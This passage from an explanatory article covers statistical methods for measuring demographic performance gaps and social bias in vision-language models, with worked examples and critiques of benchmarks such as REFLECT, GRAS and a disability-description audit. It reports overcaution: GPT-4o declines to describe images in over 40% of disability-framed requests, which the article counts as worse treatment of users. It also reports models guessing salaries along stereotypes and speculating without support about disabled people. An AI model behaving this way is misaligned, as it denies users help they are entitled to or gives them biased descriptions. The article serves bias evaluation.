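| Ratio of error rates (B to A) | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Ratio of success rates (B to A) | 0.89 | 0.96 |

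The absolute difference fell by more than half, yet group B went from having twice as many errors as group A to having three times as many. Health researchers often face this problem. In *Measuring health disparities*, Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015) note that when a disease becomes more or less common in both of two populations, the absolute and relative disparities between them can move in opposite directions.

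*Race and Mortality Revisited* points out that a difference is the same size whether the tester counts successes or failures. In the example, the ratio of success rates suggests that the groups moved closer together, while the ratio of error rates suggests that they moved apart. But a difference can look trivial when errors are rare. If an app misreads 1% of one group's medicine labels and 3% of another's, the gap is two points, although the app misreads the second group's labels three times as often.

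Ratios have the opposite weakness. When the best-served group has almost no errors, a tiny change can produce a very large ratio, as *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) explains in its comparison of measures for face verification. If one group has one error in 10,000 photographs and another has five in the same number, the ratio is 5, but one more error in the first group would halve it.

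Some testers report only the result for the worst-served group. Members of that group can then see what to expect, and a developer can't improve the reported score by making the app worse for everyone else. But readers can't tell whether other groups are served much better, and a small group may have the lowest score only by chance.

With many groups, a measure of spread can summarise the differences between them in one number. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is the average difference in error rate between pairs of groups, divided by twice the average error rate. It is 0 when all groups have the same error rate. For two groups with error rates of 5% and 20%, it is 15 / (2 × 12.5) = 0.6.

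How a tester groups people can change the Gini coefficient. If the tester splits the better-served group into younger and older people, and both have an error rate of 5%, the coefficient falls to 0.5 although nobody's results have changed. To discourage such manipulation, *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (2022) recommends that testers who report a Gini coefficient also state how they defined the groups and how large each one was. Even face recognition has no settled summary measure, and those on the *FRTE Demographics* page of NIST, the US standards institute, are still drafts.

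The safest practice is to publish every group's error rate and sample size, since readers can use them to calculate any of these summaries. Error rates don't measure differences between groups in the text a model generates about people. Those differences need other measures, such as the total variation distance used in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026).

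### How design choices changed the gaps for CLIP

Hall and colleagues tested how much such decisions matter by repeating the same comparison with several designs. They ran a version of CLIP on images from MS-COCO and from Visual Genome, a set of 108,000 photographs in which people had marked and named the objects.

Neither dataset has gender labels. Like earlier researchers, Hall and colleagues sorted images into "man" and "woman" groups by looking for words such as "groom" and "bride" in the annotations, and dropped images that matched both. In their starting design, they also followed earlier work by using average precision without adjusting for prevalence. In the final design, they cleaned up the group labels and, in both groups, drew five images without the object for every image with it.

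A second study compared two object classifiers, ViT and TResNet, on the Dollar Street photographs. These models recognise only a fixed list of categories, so someone has to match each Dollar Street label to a category. "Parking lots", for example, could be matched to "garage" or "parking meter".

Across the two studies, the changes in design affected the measured gaps in every possible way:

- **Smaller gaps:** CLIP at first seemed better at recognising umbrellas, dresses and hair in images of women. With equal prevalence, these gaps shrank or disappeared.
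- **Reversed gaps:** For earrings and helmets, the group with the better result switched.
- **New gaps:** Averaged over all objects, the starting design showed no significant difference between men and women. The final design showed that CLIP did better on images of men.
- **Larger gaps:** ViT's disadvantage on photographs from Africa was greater when the researchers matched the labels to a list of 1,000 categories than when they used a list of about 22,000.

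The design could even change which of two models looked fairer. For bookcases, it determined whether ViT or TResNet had the larger gap between continents.

True and false positive rates were less sensitive to prevalence, as expected, but more sensitive to how the researchers assigned images to groups. Annotators had often labelled a large and a small animal "mother" and "child", so some images in the "woman" group showed animals. Removing those words reduced the gap for "bear". Changing the set of images also changed the threshold for each object, which may explain some of the other shifts.

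Hall and colleagues recommend equalising prevalence whenever testers use average precision, and checking the images to confirm that the group labels mean what they seem to mean. They also advise reporting results for each object, because an average can hide large gaps, and trying more than one way of matching labels to categories. Finally, they recommend dropping objects with too few images. This makes the results more reliable, but for an assistive tool it may remove the objects that matter most, such as canes and Braille displays. It would be better to collect more photographs of them.

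Some large gaps remained in the final design, many involving labels that meant different things in different groups. Annotators had labelled hair ties as "neckties" much more often in images of women. About 30% of the photographs of "showers" from Asia showed a bucket or basin, compared with fewer than 5% of those from Europe. A model that identifies the object as a bucket is marked wrong, which lowers its score for Asia. Dollar Street has the same problem with newspapers labelled "toilet paper".

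Testers of generative models also have to choose how to word their questions. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) tested five such models and found that rephrasing a question significantly changed how often they answered "yes" to questions about people's traits. It recommends using several wordings, because a single one could misrepresent a model's bias.

### How many photographs a comparison needs

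Even a well-designed test measures a gap with some error, because a different set of photographs would have given slightly different scores. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If testers repeated the test many times with new photographs, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true gap. For accuracies p₁ and p₂ measured on n₁ and n₂ photographs, the interval extends on either side of the measured gap by about:

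1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Suppose an app is right for 90 of 100 photographs from one group and 85 of 100 from another. The measured gap is 5 points, and the formula gives a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.0009 + 0.001275), or about 9 points. The true gap could plausibly be anything from 14 points in favor of the first group to 4 points in favor of the second.

Before collecting any photographs, a tester can work out how many would be enough. Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a gap of a given size if it exists. The usual target is 80%, which requires about this many photographs in each group:

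n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For accuracies of 90% and 85%, n is about 680. Smaller gaps need far more.

| True accuracies | Gap | Photographs per group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 10 points | about 200 |
| 90% and 85% | 5 points | about 680 |
| 90% and 87.5% | 2.5 points | about 2,500 |
| 90% and 89% | 1 point | about 14,700 |

With only 100 photographs per group, a test would detect the 5-point gap about 19% of the time. Only a measured gap of about 9 points or more would be statistically significant, so any estimate that reached significance would exaggerate the gap. A large gap reported by a small study may therefore be an overestimate, and a small study that reports no gap is weak evidence that none exists.

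Adding photographs from the larger group helps little. If the tester had 10,000 photographs from the group with 90% accuracy but still only 100 from the other, the margin of error would fall from 9 points to 7. The smaller group limits how precise the comparison can be, which is a serious problem for datasets like FHIBE, where the median intersectional group has nine images.

Some groups are too small to provide conclusive evidence of a disparity, however badly a tool performs on them. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates the smallest disparity detectable in a group of a given size. For instance, if a tool fails on 40% of all photographs, it will fail on three in a row 6.4% of the time by chance. A group with three photographs therefore can't show a statistically significant gap at the usual 5% level, even if the tool gets all three wrong.

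These formulas are also valid only if every photograph is a separate piece of evidence. A tool's results tend to be similar across photographs of the same person, or by the same person. In the extreme case, where a tool gets either all or none of each person's photographs right, 680 photographs of 68 people provide only as much evidence as 68 photographs of different people.

In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the errors of five commercial speech-recognition systems on 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers. When they treated each recording as independent, they found gaps by race and by gender, plus an extra effect for particular combinations of the two. When they averaged each speaker's recordings first, the intervals became much wider. The gaps by race and gender remained,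 but the evidence for an extra effect disappeared.

An interval also shows when a pass or fail verdict could easily change. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) repeated fairness audits of the same models under different numerical settings, with a gap of 0.05 as the limit for passing. Six of the 17 verdicts whose interval included 0.05 changed, while none of the other 43 did. Most of the changes involved models for tabular data, but an auditor of any tool could reasonably report "undecided" when the interval includes the limit.

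### Comparing many groups

The more groups a tester compares, the more likely chance alone is to produce a gap that looks like bias. Suppose an app is exactly 90% accurate for each of ten groups, and the tester has 50 photographs from each. The gap between the highest and lowest scores will average about 13 percentage points, because the tester is comparing the luckiest group with the unluckiest. With 500 photographs from each group, it would still average about 4 points.

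In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) ran simulations that divided 5,000 people into between five and 150 groups. Every summary of disparity they examined, including differences, ratios and measures of spread, overstated the true disparities, and the error grew as the groups became smaller. A tester could therefore conclude that a model is less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age groups just because the language groups are smaller.

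Their remedy uses the variance, a measure of spread, because its expected error has a simple formula. The tester calculates the variance of the groups' scores and subtracts the part that chance would produce on its own:

corrected variance = variance of the measured scores − average of p(1 − p)/n across the groups

In the example with 50 photographs per group, chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, or a variance of 18. If the ten measured scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, their variance would be 25. The corrected variance would be 7, a standard deviation of 2.6 points.

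Testers often calculate an interval for such a figure with the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the data they already have. This resampling adds more chance variation, which Lum and colleagues also subtract. When they applied their method to a model that predicts income from US census data, the apparent gaps in true positive rate by race and by age were no longer statistically significant.

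Testing each gap separately creates a related problem, multiple comparisons. A test at the 5% level finds a gap 5% of the time when none exists. In 20 independent tests of a perfectly fair tool, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Comparing every pair of groups also adds tests quickly, since ten groups form 45 pairs. Hall and colleagues' starting design covered 364 objects in Visual Genome, so about 18 would show a significant gap by chance even if CLIP had no gender gap.

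The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each gap needs a p-value of at most 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025 to count as significant, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The stricter threshold lowers power, so a tester needs about 1,300 photographs per group instead of 680 to detect the gap between 90% and 85%.

The correction is stricter than necessary when the tests overlap, as they do if one compares women with men and another compares older women with older men. In simulations in *Model-based simultaneous inference for multiple subgroups and multiple endpoints* (2020), testing a whole population and a subgroup without correction gave a false alarm 7% to 9% of the time, compared with the almost 10% expected from two independent tests. Methods that account for the overlap can keep more statistical power.

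A confirmatory test avoids much of the multiple-comparisons problem because it covers only a few comparisons chosen in advance. After an exploratory test, testers can recheck the largest gaps on new photographs. A strict correction across hundreds of small groups may protect the developer from false claims of bias but miss real harm to people in those groups.

### Estimating performance for very small groups

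Small groups are common even in fairly large datasets. In a sample of 5,000 patients with diabetes, Herlihy and colleagues found 620 women over 80, only six of whom were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 groups they formed by race, age and gender had fewer than 25 patients. Testers usually leave such groups out or merge them into "other", so harms specific to those groups can go unnoticed.

Herlihy and colleagues' alternative, structured regression, uses data from related groups. The estimate for Hispanic women over 80 starts from an overall baseline and adds adjustments for being Hispanic, for being a woman and for being over 80. It can also include an adjustment for that exact combination, and others for features that might explain a gap, such as the number of diagnoses. Written as an equation, the estimate for group a is:

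μₐ = θ₀ + **θ** · **φ**ₐ

Here θ₀ is the baseline, **φ**ₐ lists the features of the group, and **θ** contains the size of each adjustment. The method chooses the values that minimise:

Σₐ (μₐ − Zₐ)² / σₐ² + λ × (sum of the absolute sizes of the adjustments)

Zₐ is the group's measured score, and σₐ² is the variance of that score. Dividing by the variance gives more weight to large groups, whose scores are more reliable. The second term penalizes adjustments. If λ is zero, every group keeps its measured score, and if λ is very large, all groups get the same estimate. The researchers chose the value in between that best predicted held-out data. A group of six patients rarely provides enough evidence to justify its own adjustment, so its estimate depends mostly on results for other Hispanic people, other women and other people over 80.

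To test the method, the researchers trained a model to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. They treated 73,988 admissions as the full population, so they knew each group's true result, and repeatedly drew samples of 5,000. Structured regression was much more accurate than scoring each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. This gain is useful but modest, and some intervals remained too wide to show whether a gap existed.

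Two older methods that also pull extreme scores towards the average, one of them called empirical Bayes, did nearly as well. Suppose an app is about 90% accurate overall, and its true accuracy typically varies between groups by about 5 points. It scores 67% on a group with nine photographs. Chance alone would move a score based on nine photographs by about 10 points, so empirical Bayes keeps only 5² / (5² + 10²), or a fifth, of the score's distance from the average, which gives an estimate of about 85%. If the group had 900 photographs and the same score, the estimate would be just under 68%.

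An estimate of 85% is sensible because chance has lowered the scores of most tiny groups that score very badly. But if the app really fails a third of the time for this group, the method hides most of the problem. Structured regression carries the same risk, particularly when a harm affects only one combination of attributes.

The method assumes that each group's measured score is right on average, so it can't correct for biased sampling or faulty labels. It also assumes that the variance of a score depends only on the group's size. This isn't quite true for accuracy, which varies more by chance near 50% than near 90%. According to Herlihy and colleagues, a poor estimate of the variance makes the results less precise, but they still approach the true values as groups grow. The researchers tested the method only on the hospital and speech data, so it may not work as well for image descriptions.

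*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) introduces a related method that was more accurate than structured regression on two datasets and about as good or better on a third. It can also combine results from several organisations that use the same model, which need to share only each group's average score and size. In a test on US census data, combining results roughly halved the typical error compared with separate scores. Companies that build description apps on the same underlying model could therefore pool their results without exchanging users' photographs. However, Khodak and colleagues warn that their method biases estimates towards smaller disparities, and they advise testers to examine the confidence intervals as well.

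### When equal scores are unfair

Even a perfectly measured gap can mislead. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (NeurIPS 2025) that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness. Their main examples come from health care, where poverty and discrimination affect how ill people are and how their illnesses appear. When groups differ in these ways, even the best possible model will usually perform differently across them, however much data its developers have.

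The same reasoning applies to photographs. Suppose three equal-sized groups use an app and differ in how many of their photographs are sharp.

| Group | Sharp photographs | Accuracy when sharp | Accuracy when blurred | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 95% | 70% | 90% |
| B | 40% | 95% | 70% | 80% |
| C | 80% | 85% | 60% | 80% |

Sharpness is a confounder here, as visibility was for the person detectors. It alone produces the 10-point gap between A and B. Groups B and C have equal scores in the last column, even though the app is 10 points worse for C than for B on both kinds of photograph.

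Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a "controlled evaluation". The tester chooses a factor that might explain the gap, such as sharpness, and reweights the photographs from all the groups so that their distribution of sharpness matches that of one group. Each photograph's weight is proportional to the probability that a photograph with its level of sharpness comes from that group. The tester then subtracts the reweighted score from the group's actual score.

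In the example, the app is right for 91% of all sharp photographs and 68% of all blurred ones. Group C's mix of 80% sharp and 20% blurred photographs gives an expected accuracy of 86.4%. Its actual accuracy is 80%, a shortfall of 6.4 points that blur does not explain. Group B's mix gives an expected accuracy of 77.2%, and its actual accuracy is also 80%, which is 2.8 points better than expected.

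The result depends on which factor the tester reweights by, and choosing the right one requires assumptions about why the groups differ. Pfohl and colleagues work through several cases. If groups differ only in the information the model receives, and that information has the same meaning for everyone, then reweighting by it explains the gap. If groups differ only in how often each correct answer occurs, the tester should reweight by the correct answer. This might apply if blind people photographed more canes than sighted people, but the canes looked the same. Reweighting by the correct answer works only if the model doesn't use group membership to make its predictions.

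Neither adjustment is enough if the same thing looks different in different groups, as toilets do in rich and poor homes. A tester can't work out which of these situations applies from the scores alone, without knowing something about the people and how they take their photographs. Reweighting can help test assumptions about these things, as the researchers did with simulated and US census data, but it can't replace them.

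A gap that can be explained may still be a fault in the model. Pfohl and colleagues caution that a controlled evaluation can make a badly trained model look acceptable. If the app fails on blurred photographs because its developers never trained it on any, reweighting by blur will make group B's disadvantage disappear from the results. Hiding that disadvantage would be a serious mistake in a tool for blind people, because the developers could have trained the app on such photographs. Testers should report the gap both with and without the control.

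It is also a mistake to control for too much. A photograph of a person usually shows their apparent gender and age, so matching everything visible in the image would leave almost no comparable photographs from other groups. Controlling for specific factors such as blur and lighting is more useful.

Selection bias is harder to fix because it affects which cases enter the data. A well-trained model's predictions can still hold for everyone if the chance of inclusion depends only on someone's group or on the information the model receives, but they generally don't if it also depends on the correct answer. Pfohl and colleagues warn that both ordinary and controlled comparisons may then be invalid, and that testers can't detect the problem from the collected data without knowing how the cases were selected.

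This could happen with an app's own records. Suppose the app is right 80% of the time for two groups. People in one group save every answer, while people in the other delete half of the wrong ones. The saved records will show 80% accuracy for the first group and 89% for the second, a 9-point gap even though the app is equally accurate for both. Reweighting by blur or lighting would not reveal the cause. The tester would have to find out what people delete, or record every attempt before they can delete it.

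## Testing what models say about people: matched images and refusals

Testers often can't score a description of a person for accuracy because there is no single right answer. If a blind user asks about a photograph of a colleague, "a woman working at a computer" and "a smiling employee in a blue jacket" may both be correct. Testers can still check whether an app tends to mention smiles for women and jobs for men.

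Ordinary photographs are a poor basis for comparing what a model says about different groups because they differ in more than the people. If the women in a test set stand in kitchens more often than the men, an accurate model will mention kitchens more often for women. Clothing, pose and lighting can confound the comparison in the same way. Matched images, also called counterfactual images, remove most of these confounders. The tester shows the model several versions of one picture that differ only in the person's apparent race or gender and looks for consistent differences in the answers.

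### Ten faces in the same photograph

Some matched sets consist entirely of computer-generated pictures. These are easy to control, but they may contain the image generator's stereotypes. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, started from real photographs instead. They chose eight for each of six occupations: CEO, doctor, lawyer, teacher, nurse and cook. They then used Google's image editor Nano Banana Pro to produce ten versions of each photograph, showing a man and a woman from each of five groups (White, Black, Asian, Latino and Middle Eastern). The dataset, FOCUS, has 480 images.

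The researchers instructed the editor to change the face and keep the background, clothing, pose, expression, lighting and approximate age. Hair and accessories could change where the new face would otherwise look odd. In a pixel-by-pixel comparison of the versions, the average difference was 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it, so the edits were mostly confined to the face. GPT-4o identified both the intended race and the intended gender in 97.9% of a sample of the images.

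### Whether the editing creates the gap

Editing a face can introduce unintended differences. If the editor made the women smile more, for example, a model might prefer to approach them because of the smile. Chen and colleagues used a model to label each expression and found that 12.1% of the images differed from the usual expression for their source photograph. Removing these images from the test of whom a model would rather approach barely changed the ranking of the groups (rank correlation of 0.94).

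Another worry is that the gender gap in guessed salary comes from images that look strange, such as a woman's face on a man's body. The researchers split the images by whether the new face matched the gender of the person originally photographed. The gap was 0.112 for matching images and 0.148 for mismatched ones, so mismatch may have enlarged the gap a little but did not create it.

The check with a second image editor is less reassuring. The researchers remade 120 of the images with an OpenAI editor and asked three models to guess salary and education again. For each occupation, they compared the direction of the race and gender gaps under the two editors. In five of the 12 comparisons, the direction matched for only half the occupations, as expected by chance. Much of this disagreement is probably noise, because each occupation had only two source photographs. Still, the direction of a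 gap for one occupation in one model may depend on the editing software.

None of these checks measured apparent age, and the editor could have made faces in some groups look older or younger. A tester could check for this by asking people to estimate the age of every edited face without telling them what the test is for.

A single pair of images is weak evidence, even when the editing is good. Flipping a photograph left to right changes nothing about the person, yet it changed the guessed salary bracket for about 18% of the images tested. If the man in one pair gets a higher bracket than the woman, the difference could easily be due to chance. Reliable evidence of bias requires a pattern across many source photographs, of which FOCUS has 48.

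### Gaps that change with the question

Chen and colleagues used FOCUS to build REFLECT, a benchmark with three tasks. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-VL2, though not every model produced usable results on every task.

In the first task, the researchers showed each model two versions of the same photograph and asked which person probably earned more, which was better educated, or which it would feel more comfortable asking for directions. They asked every question twice, swapping the order of the images, and kept an answer only if the model chose the same person both times. The models chose men more often as the higher earners, and chose people from almost every other group over Black women. They chose women more often as the person to ask for directions.

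The ten groups form 45 pairings. The table gives the share of pairings in which one group won more than 90% of the time.

| Model | Income | Education | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 74% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 68% | 7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 63% | 1% | 21% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 59% | 16% | 28% |

These figures look extreme partly because a forced choice doesn't measure the size of a preference. If a model guessed $61,000 for the White man and $60,000 for the Black woman in every photograph, it would pick the man 48 times out of 48, although its guesses differed by less than 2%. The prompt also told the models to imitate how people in society might judge others, even if the judgement was a stereotype. Doing this well shows that a model has learned the stereotypes, but not that it would apply them unasked.

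The second task showed one image at a time and asked for a salary bracket or an education level, without any instruction to imitate society. Average guessed salaries were higher for men than for women. GPT-5 guessed higher education levels for women, although it had tended to choose the man as better educated when comparing two images.

The gender gaps in this task were also small enough to be doubtful. Chen and colleagues resampled the source photographs to get confidence intervals for eight combinations of model and question. The interval for the average gender gap excluded zero in only one combination, and the interval for the average racial gap excluded zero in four. They point out that the intervals for another measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, excluded zero in all eight. This measure compares the full spread of a group's answers with everyone's, so it can detect differences that an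 average misses. But that result adds little evidence, because the divergence can never be negative and chance alone pushes it above zero.

The third task came closest to a real decision. The model received a job title, a short biography and a portrait, and recommended a salary. Each portrait appeared with each of 50 biographies, which gave 24,000 cases. The largest race gaps were for CEOs. With Llama, race made a statistically significant difference in all six occupations. With GPT-5, only one of 18 tests for race, gender and their combination was significant, about what chance would produce. A few very high salaries can keep such tests from detecting a real gap, so this result doesn't rule one out. Still, GPT-5 showed no clear gap when it also had a biography, although its choices between two faces alone were very one-sided.

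An auditor would call GPT-5 severely biased after running only the first task but might pass it after running only the third. The sensible choice is the task closest to how the product is used, but none of the three is very close to describing a photograph.

Matching matters most when the alternative is a collection of unrelated photographs. For Gemini's salary guesses, the divergence for Middle Eastern people was 25.8 on VisBias, an older set of ordinary photographs, and 2.1 on the matched images in FOCUS. Background and clothing may account for much of that difference, though the two sets also show different people. For guesses about Black people's education, the divergence was lower on VisBias (2.5) than on FOCUS (4.9), so ordinary photographs can hide a gap as well as inflate one. A matched test isolates the effect of the face, but it doesn't predict the total difference in what blind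 users will hear, because their own photographs also include backgrounds and clothing.

### A hundred traits, five wordings

In August 2025, *Ask Me Again Differently* introduced GRAS, a benchmark that covers more groups than FOCUS but doesn't use matched images. It uses 3,570 faces from FairFace to compare genders, races and age groups, and 1,440 faces from another collection to compare the ten Monk skin tones. For each face, the model answers whether the person has each of 100 traits, such as "honest" or "cruel". Each question is worded five ways, which makes 2.5 million questions per model. The researchers measure the probability that the model's next word is "Yes", so nobody needs to interpret the replies.

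The tested traits can't be seen in a photograph, so group differences in the probabilities that models assign to them should reflect bias. Four of the five models gave women average or below-average probabilities for all 50 negative traits. Men were above average on 62% to 100% of those traits, depending on the model, and Middle Eastern people on 88% to 100%. The three darkest skin tones were above average on at least 80% of the negative traits, except that BLIP-2 placed the darkest above average on only 10%. However, results did not worsen steadily from light to dark skin. The lightest tone was above average on at most 16% of the positive traits in any model, while the fourth and fifth tones usually did best.

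GRAS also gives each model a single score from 0 to 100. A trait counts as biased for race, for example, if the differences between racial groups are statistically significant in at least one of the five wordings. The score is the average number of biased traits across gender, race, age and skin tone. All five models scored between 98 and 100.

Almost any model would get a high score on this measure. With thousands of images, a difference far too small to matter can be statistically significant. A trait also counts if any one of five tests finds a difference, so even a perfectly fair model would fail on up to about 23% of traits by chance. And since every model scores at least 98, the scores don't show which is better.

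The percentages for positive and negative traits are more informative, but differences in facial expression could skew them, and neither collection labels expression. If the women in these photographs smile more than the men, a model could rate men as crueller because of their expressions. Matched images would fix this problem. The five models are also small and open, with roughly two to seven billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about commercial products.

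### Mentioning a disability

A tester can also keep the picture fixed and change the prompt. Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026), in *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, used 200 generated images of people at work and in everyday activities. Fifteen models described each person once after a neutral prompt, and nine more times after being asked to consider that the person might have a certain kind of disability, such as a hearing impairment or a mental health disorder. Each model therefore produced 1,800 pairs of descriptions, with both descriptions in a pair based on the same image.

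This could happen in ordinary use, such as when a blind person uploads a profile picture, mentions being blind, and asks how the picture looks. The answer should describe the picture. In one of the study's examples, a model told to consider a speech impairment suggested that a woman might be wearing her headset because of a hearing or speech difficulty.

Another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared the two descriptions in each pair. It checked for guesses about feelings or abilities that the neutral description didn't support, stereotypes such as calling someone "inspiring", and pitying language. The table shows how often it found each in descriptions from five of the models.

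| Model | Unsupported guesses | Stereotypes | Pity | Fully or partly declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.3% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Aya Vision (open version) | 75.3% | 10.3% | 13.8% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.9% | 4.1% | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 41.7% |

The models rarely expressed open insults or pity, but they often guessed. GPT-4o seems to be the exception, though it declined to give a meaningful description in over 40% of cases. A person who mentions a disability and then gets no description has also been treated worse. Guessing was most common for sensory and cognitive conditions such as autism (72.6%), compared with 39.5% for vision impairments.

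Responses also varied by race and gender. The models speculated most about White men and kept closest to the visible facts for Black women. Adding a request to be factual and avoid assumptions sharply reduced speculation in most models, from 39.1% to 4.0% in Claude Haiku 4.5, but GPT-4o still declined to answer about as often as before.

The judge had no access to the images and used the neutral description as its only source of facts, so it could flag a true detail that the description had left out. Two people checked 120 responses and agreed with the judge on unsupported guesses 90% of the time. That agreement is high enough to separate Gemma from GPT-4o, but not Gemini from Claude, which are two points apart. All 120 responses concerned vision impairments and came from 12 combinations of image and prompt, so the check can't show whether the judge is as reliable for autism, or equally reliable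 for descriptions of Black and White people.

The study also measured sentiment with word-based software, but those results are less trustworthy. In one case, a model replied that it could see no sign of a hearing impairment and added that many people's hearing loss isn't visible. This careful answer scored lower for positive sentiment than the neutral description. The paper also gives two incompatible figures for how often GPT-4o's sentiment worsened, 86.3% and 29.4%.

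A more basic problem is that the prompt asked the models to take a disability into account, so some of the speculation may come from following that instruction. A useful control would be an equally irrelevant hint, such as that the person may have grown up on a farm. If the models speculated just as much about farming, that would suggest they tend to build on any hint, including one about disability.

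### When the model declines to answer

Refusals like GPT-4o's are a problem for nearly every older test of this kind, because the tests require models to guess things about strangers, such as which of two people is more intelligent, and newer models often won't. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (August 2026), Yusuke Hirota and colleagues at NVIDIA drew 300 prompts from each of four benchmarks and had people check the replies for refusals.

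| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Three open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBBench | 83% | 100% | 80–90% |
| ModScan | 49% | 98% | 61–94% |
| VLA-gender | 97% | 98% | 71–90% |
| Pairs | 52% | 81% | 35–61% |

Refusal rates on these benchmarks included any answer that couldn't be compared across groups, such as "unsure". For a question about who looks more intelligent, "unsure" is the best answer. High refusal rates therefore mostly reflect good behaviour by the models, but they leave testers with fewer answers to compare.

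Refusals leave too few answers to measure bias precisely. If GPT-5 refuses 83% of 300 prompts, 51 answers are left. If those were split evenly between images of men and women, and the two rates being compared were near 50%, the margin of error on the gap would be about 27 percentage points. Claude gave no answers on SBBench, so the test would show no gap for it, however biased it was.

Refusals can also distort a comparison if they are more common for some groups. In REFLECT, Chen and colleagues had to discard 35% of the comparisons about asking for directions, mostly because the models refused. The share they could keep in that scenario differed between racial groups by about 11%. An auditor who analyses only the answered questions misses this difference, so the safest course is to report each group's refusal rate beside the results.

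### A photograph of the user and an unrelated task

Hirota and colleagues avoided refusals by giving models tasks unrelated to the photograph instead of asking about the person in it. Their prompts present the photograph as the user's own ("I've attached my photo"). A fair model should perform the task equally well for everyone. None of the sampled prompts led to a refusal.

They used FairFace photographs and three tasks:

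- **Stories:** The model writes about an imaginary person and must include a job, an education, a family situation and a personality. A second model extracts these details. There were 500 photographs per group.
- **Explanations:** The model explains 120 college-level terms in mathematics, physics, computer science, art, literature and music. A second model picks the most technical explanation from those written for different groups.
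- **Exam questions:** The model answers multiple-choice questions in six science and medical subjects, and the researchers compare its accuracy across groups.

All 20 models showed differences between groups. In GPT-4o's stories, for example, men were more often mechanics and women more often nurses. On a scale from 0 to 100, gender scores for stories ranged from 14.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 48.0 for InternVL3.5-14B, an open model. GPT-5 scored 14.5. The average story score across gender and race was 19.0 for the four commercial models and 29.3 for the 16 open ones. For explanations, the averages were nearly equal, at 4.5 and 4.7.

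Models' scores on different tasks were barely correlated, with coefficients between −0.11 and 0.21. Larger models weren't reliably better. Hirota and colleagues suggest that companies' continuous monitoring may explain the commercial models' lower scores, but they didn't test this.

The second models seem fairly dependable here. People agreed with the judge's choice in 97 of 100 pairs of explanations, and the ranking stayed nearly the same when either of two other models extracted the story details. But choosing between explanations and extracting details are easier tasks than deciding whether a guess about someone's feelings is justified.

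The newest models in any of these image tests date from 2025, and general statements about later models are a poor substitute for testing them. For example, Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model performs similarly to earlier Claude models on prompts about bias, but that result doesn't show how it describes people in photographs or how often it declines to.

### Total variation distance by hand

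The scores in the user-photo test come from total variation distance, which measures how far a set of shares is from an ideal one. With |A| groups, the ideal is an equal share, 1/|A|, for each:

TVD = ½ × Σ |observed share − 1/|A||

The researchers divide the result by its largest possible value, 1 − 1/|A|, and multiply by 100, so the score runs from 0 to 100.

Suppose a model writes stories from equal numbers of photographs of men and women, and 40 of the stories are about mechanics, 30 for men and 10 for women. The shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and the ideal is 0.5 each, so the distance is ½ × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25. Dividing by ½ gives 0.5, or a score of 50. With two groups, the score is the difference between the two shares, here 75% minus 25%.

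This makes it easy to check the claim in the study's appendix that men received the more technical explanation in 90% of computer science cases. A 90 to 10 split gives a score of 80, but the highest gender score for computer science among the 20 models is 17.5, or a split of about 59 to 41. The appendix also reports that White users received 27.1% of the most technical explanations and Southeast Asian users 6.8%. With seven groups, an equal share is 14.3%, so the White share alone implies a score of at least 15, yet no model's race score exceeds 8.2 in any subject. The score tables are consistent with one another and with the main results, so they are probably more reliable than these two claims, and they imply much smaller gaps in explanations.

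Some of the measured bias is also likely to be chance, because the distance can't be negative, so random differences don't cancel out when averaged. A job that appears in only one story scores 100 even if the model is fair, because one group has all of it. A job that appears in four stories scores 37.5 on average if a fair model assigns it at random. The researchers average the scores of all the jobs and don't mention leaving out rare ones, so stories may score higher than exam answers partly because they contain many rare details.

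The exam scores measure something different from the story scores, so GPT-5's 14.5 for stories does not mean 29 times as much bias as its gender score of 0.5 on the exams. For a model that is right 90% of the time, an exam score of 0.5 would mean a gap of 0.9 percentage points.

A simple remedy is to shuffle the group labels at random, recalculate the score many times, and compare the original score with this baseline. The study reports neither this baseline nor confidence intervals, so small differences between models could be due to chance. The largest gaps are harder to attribute to chance because they follow stereotypes, with mechanics for men and nurses for women.

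### Bias or personalisation

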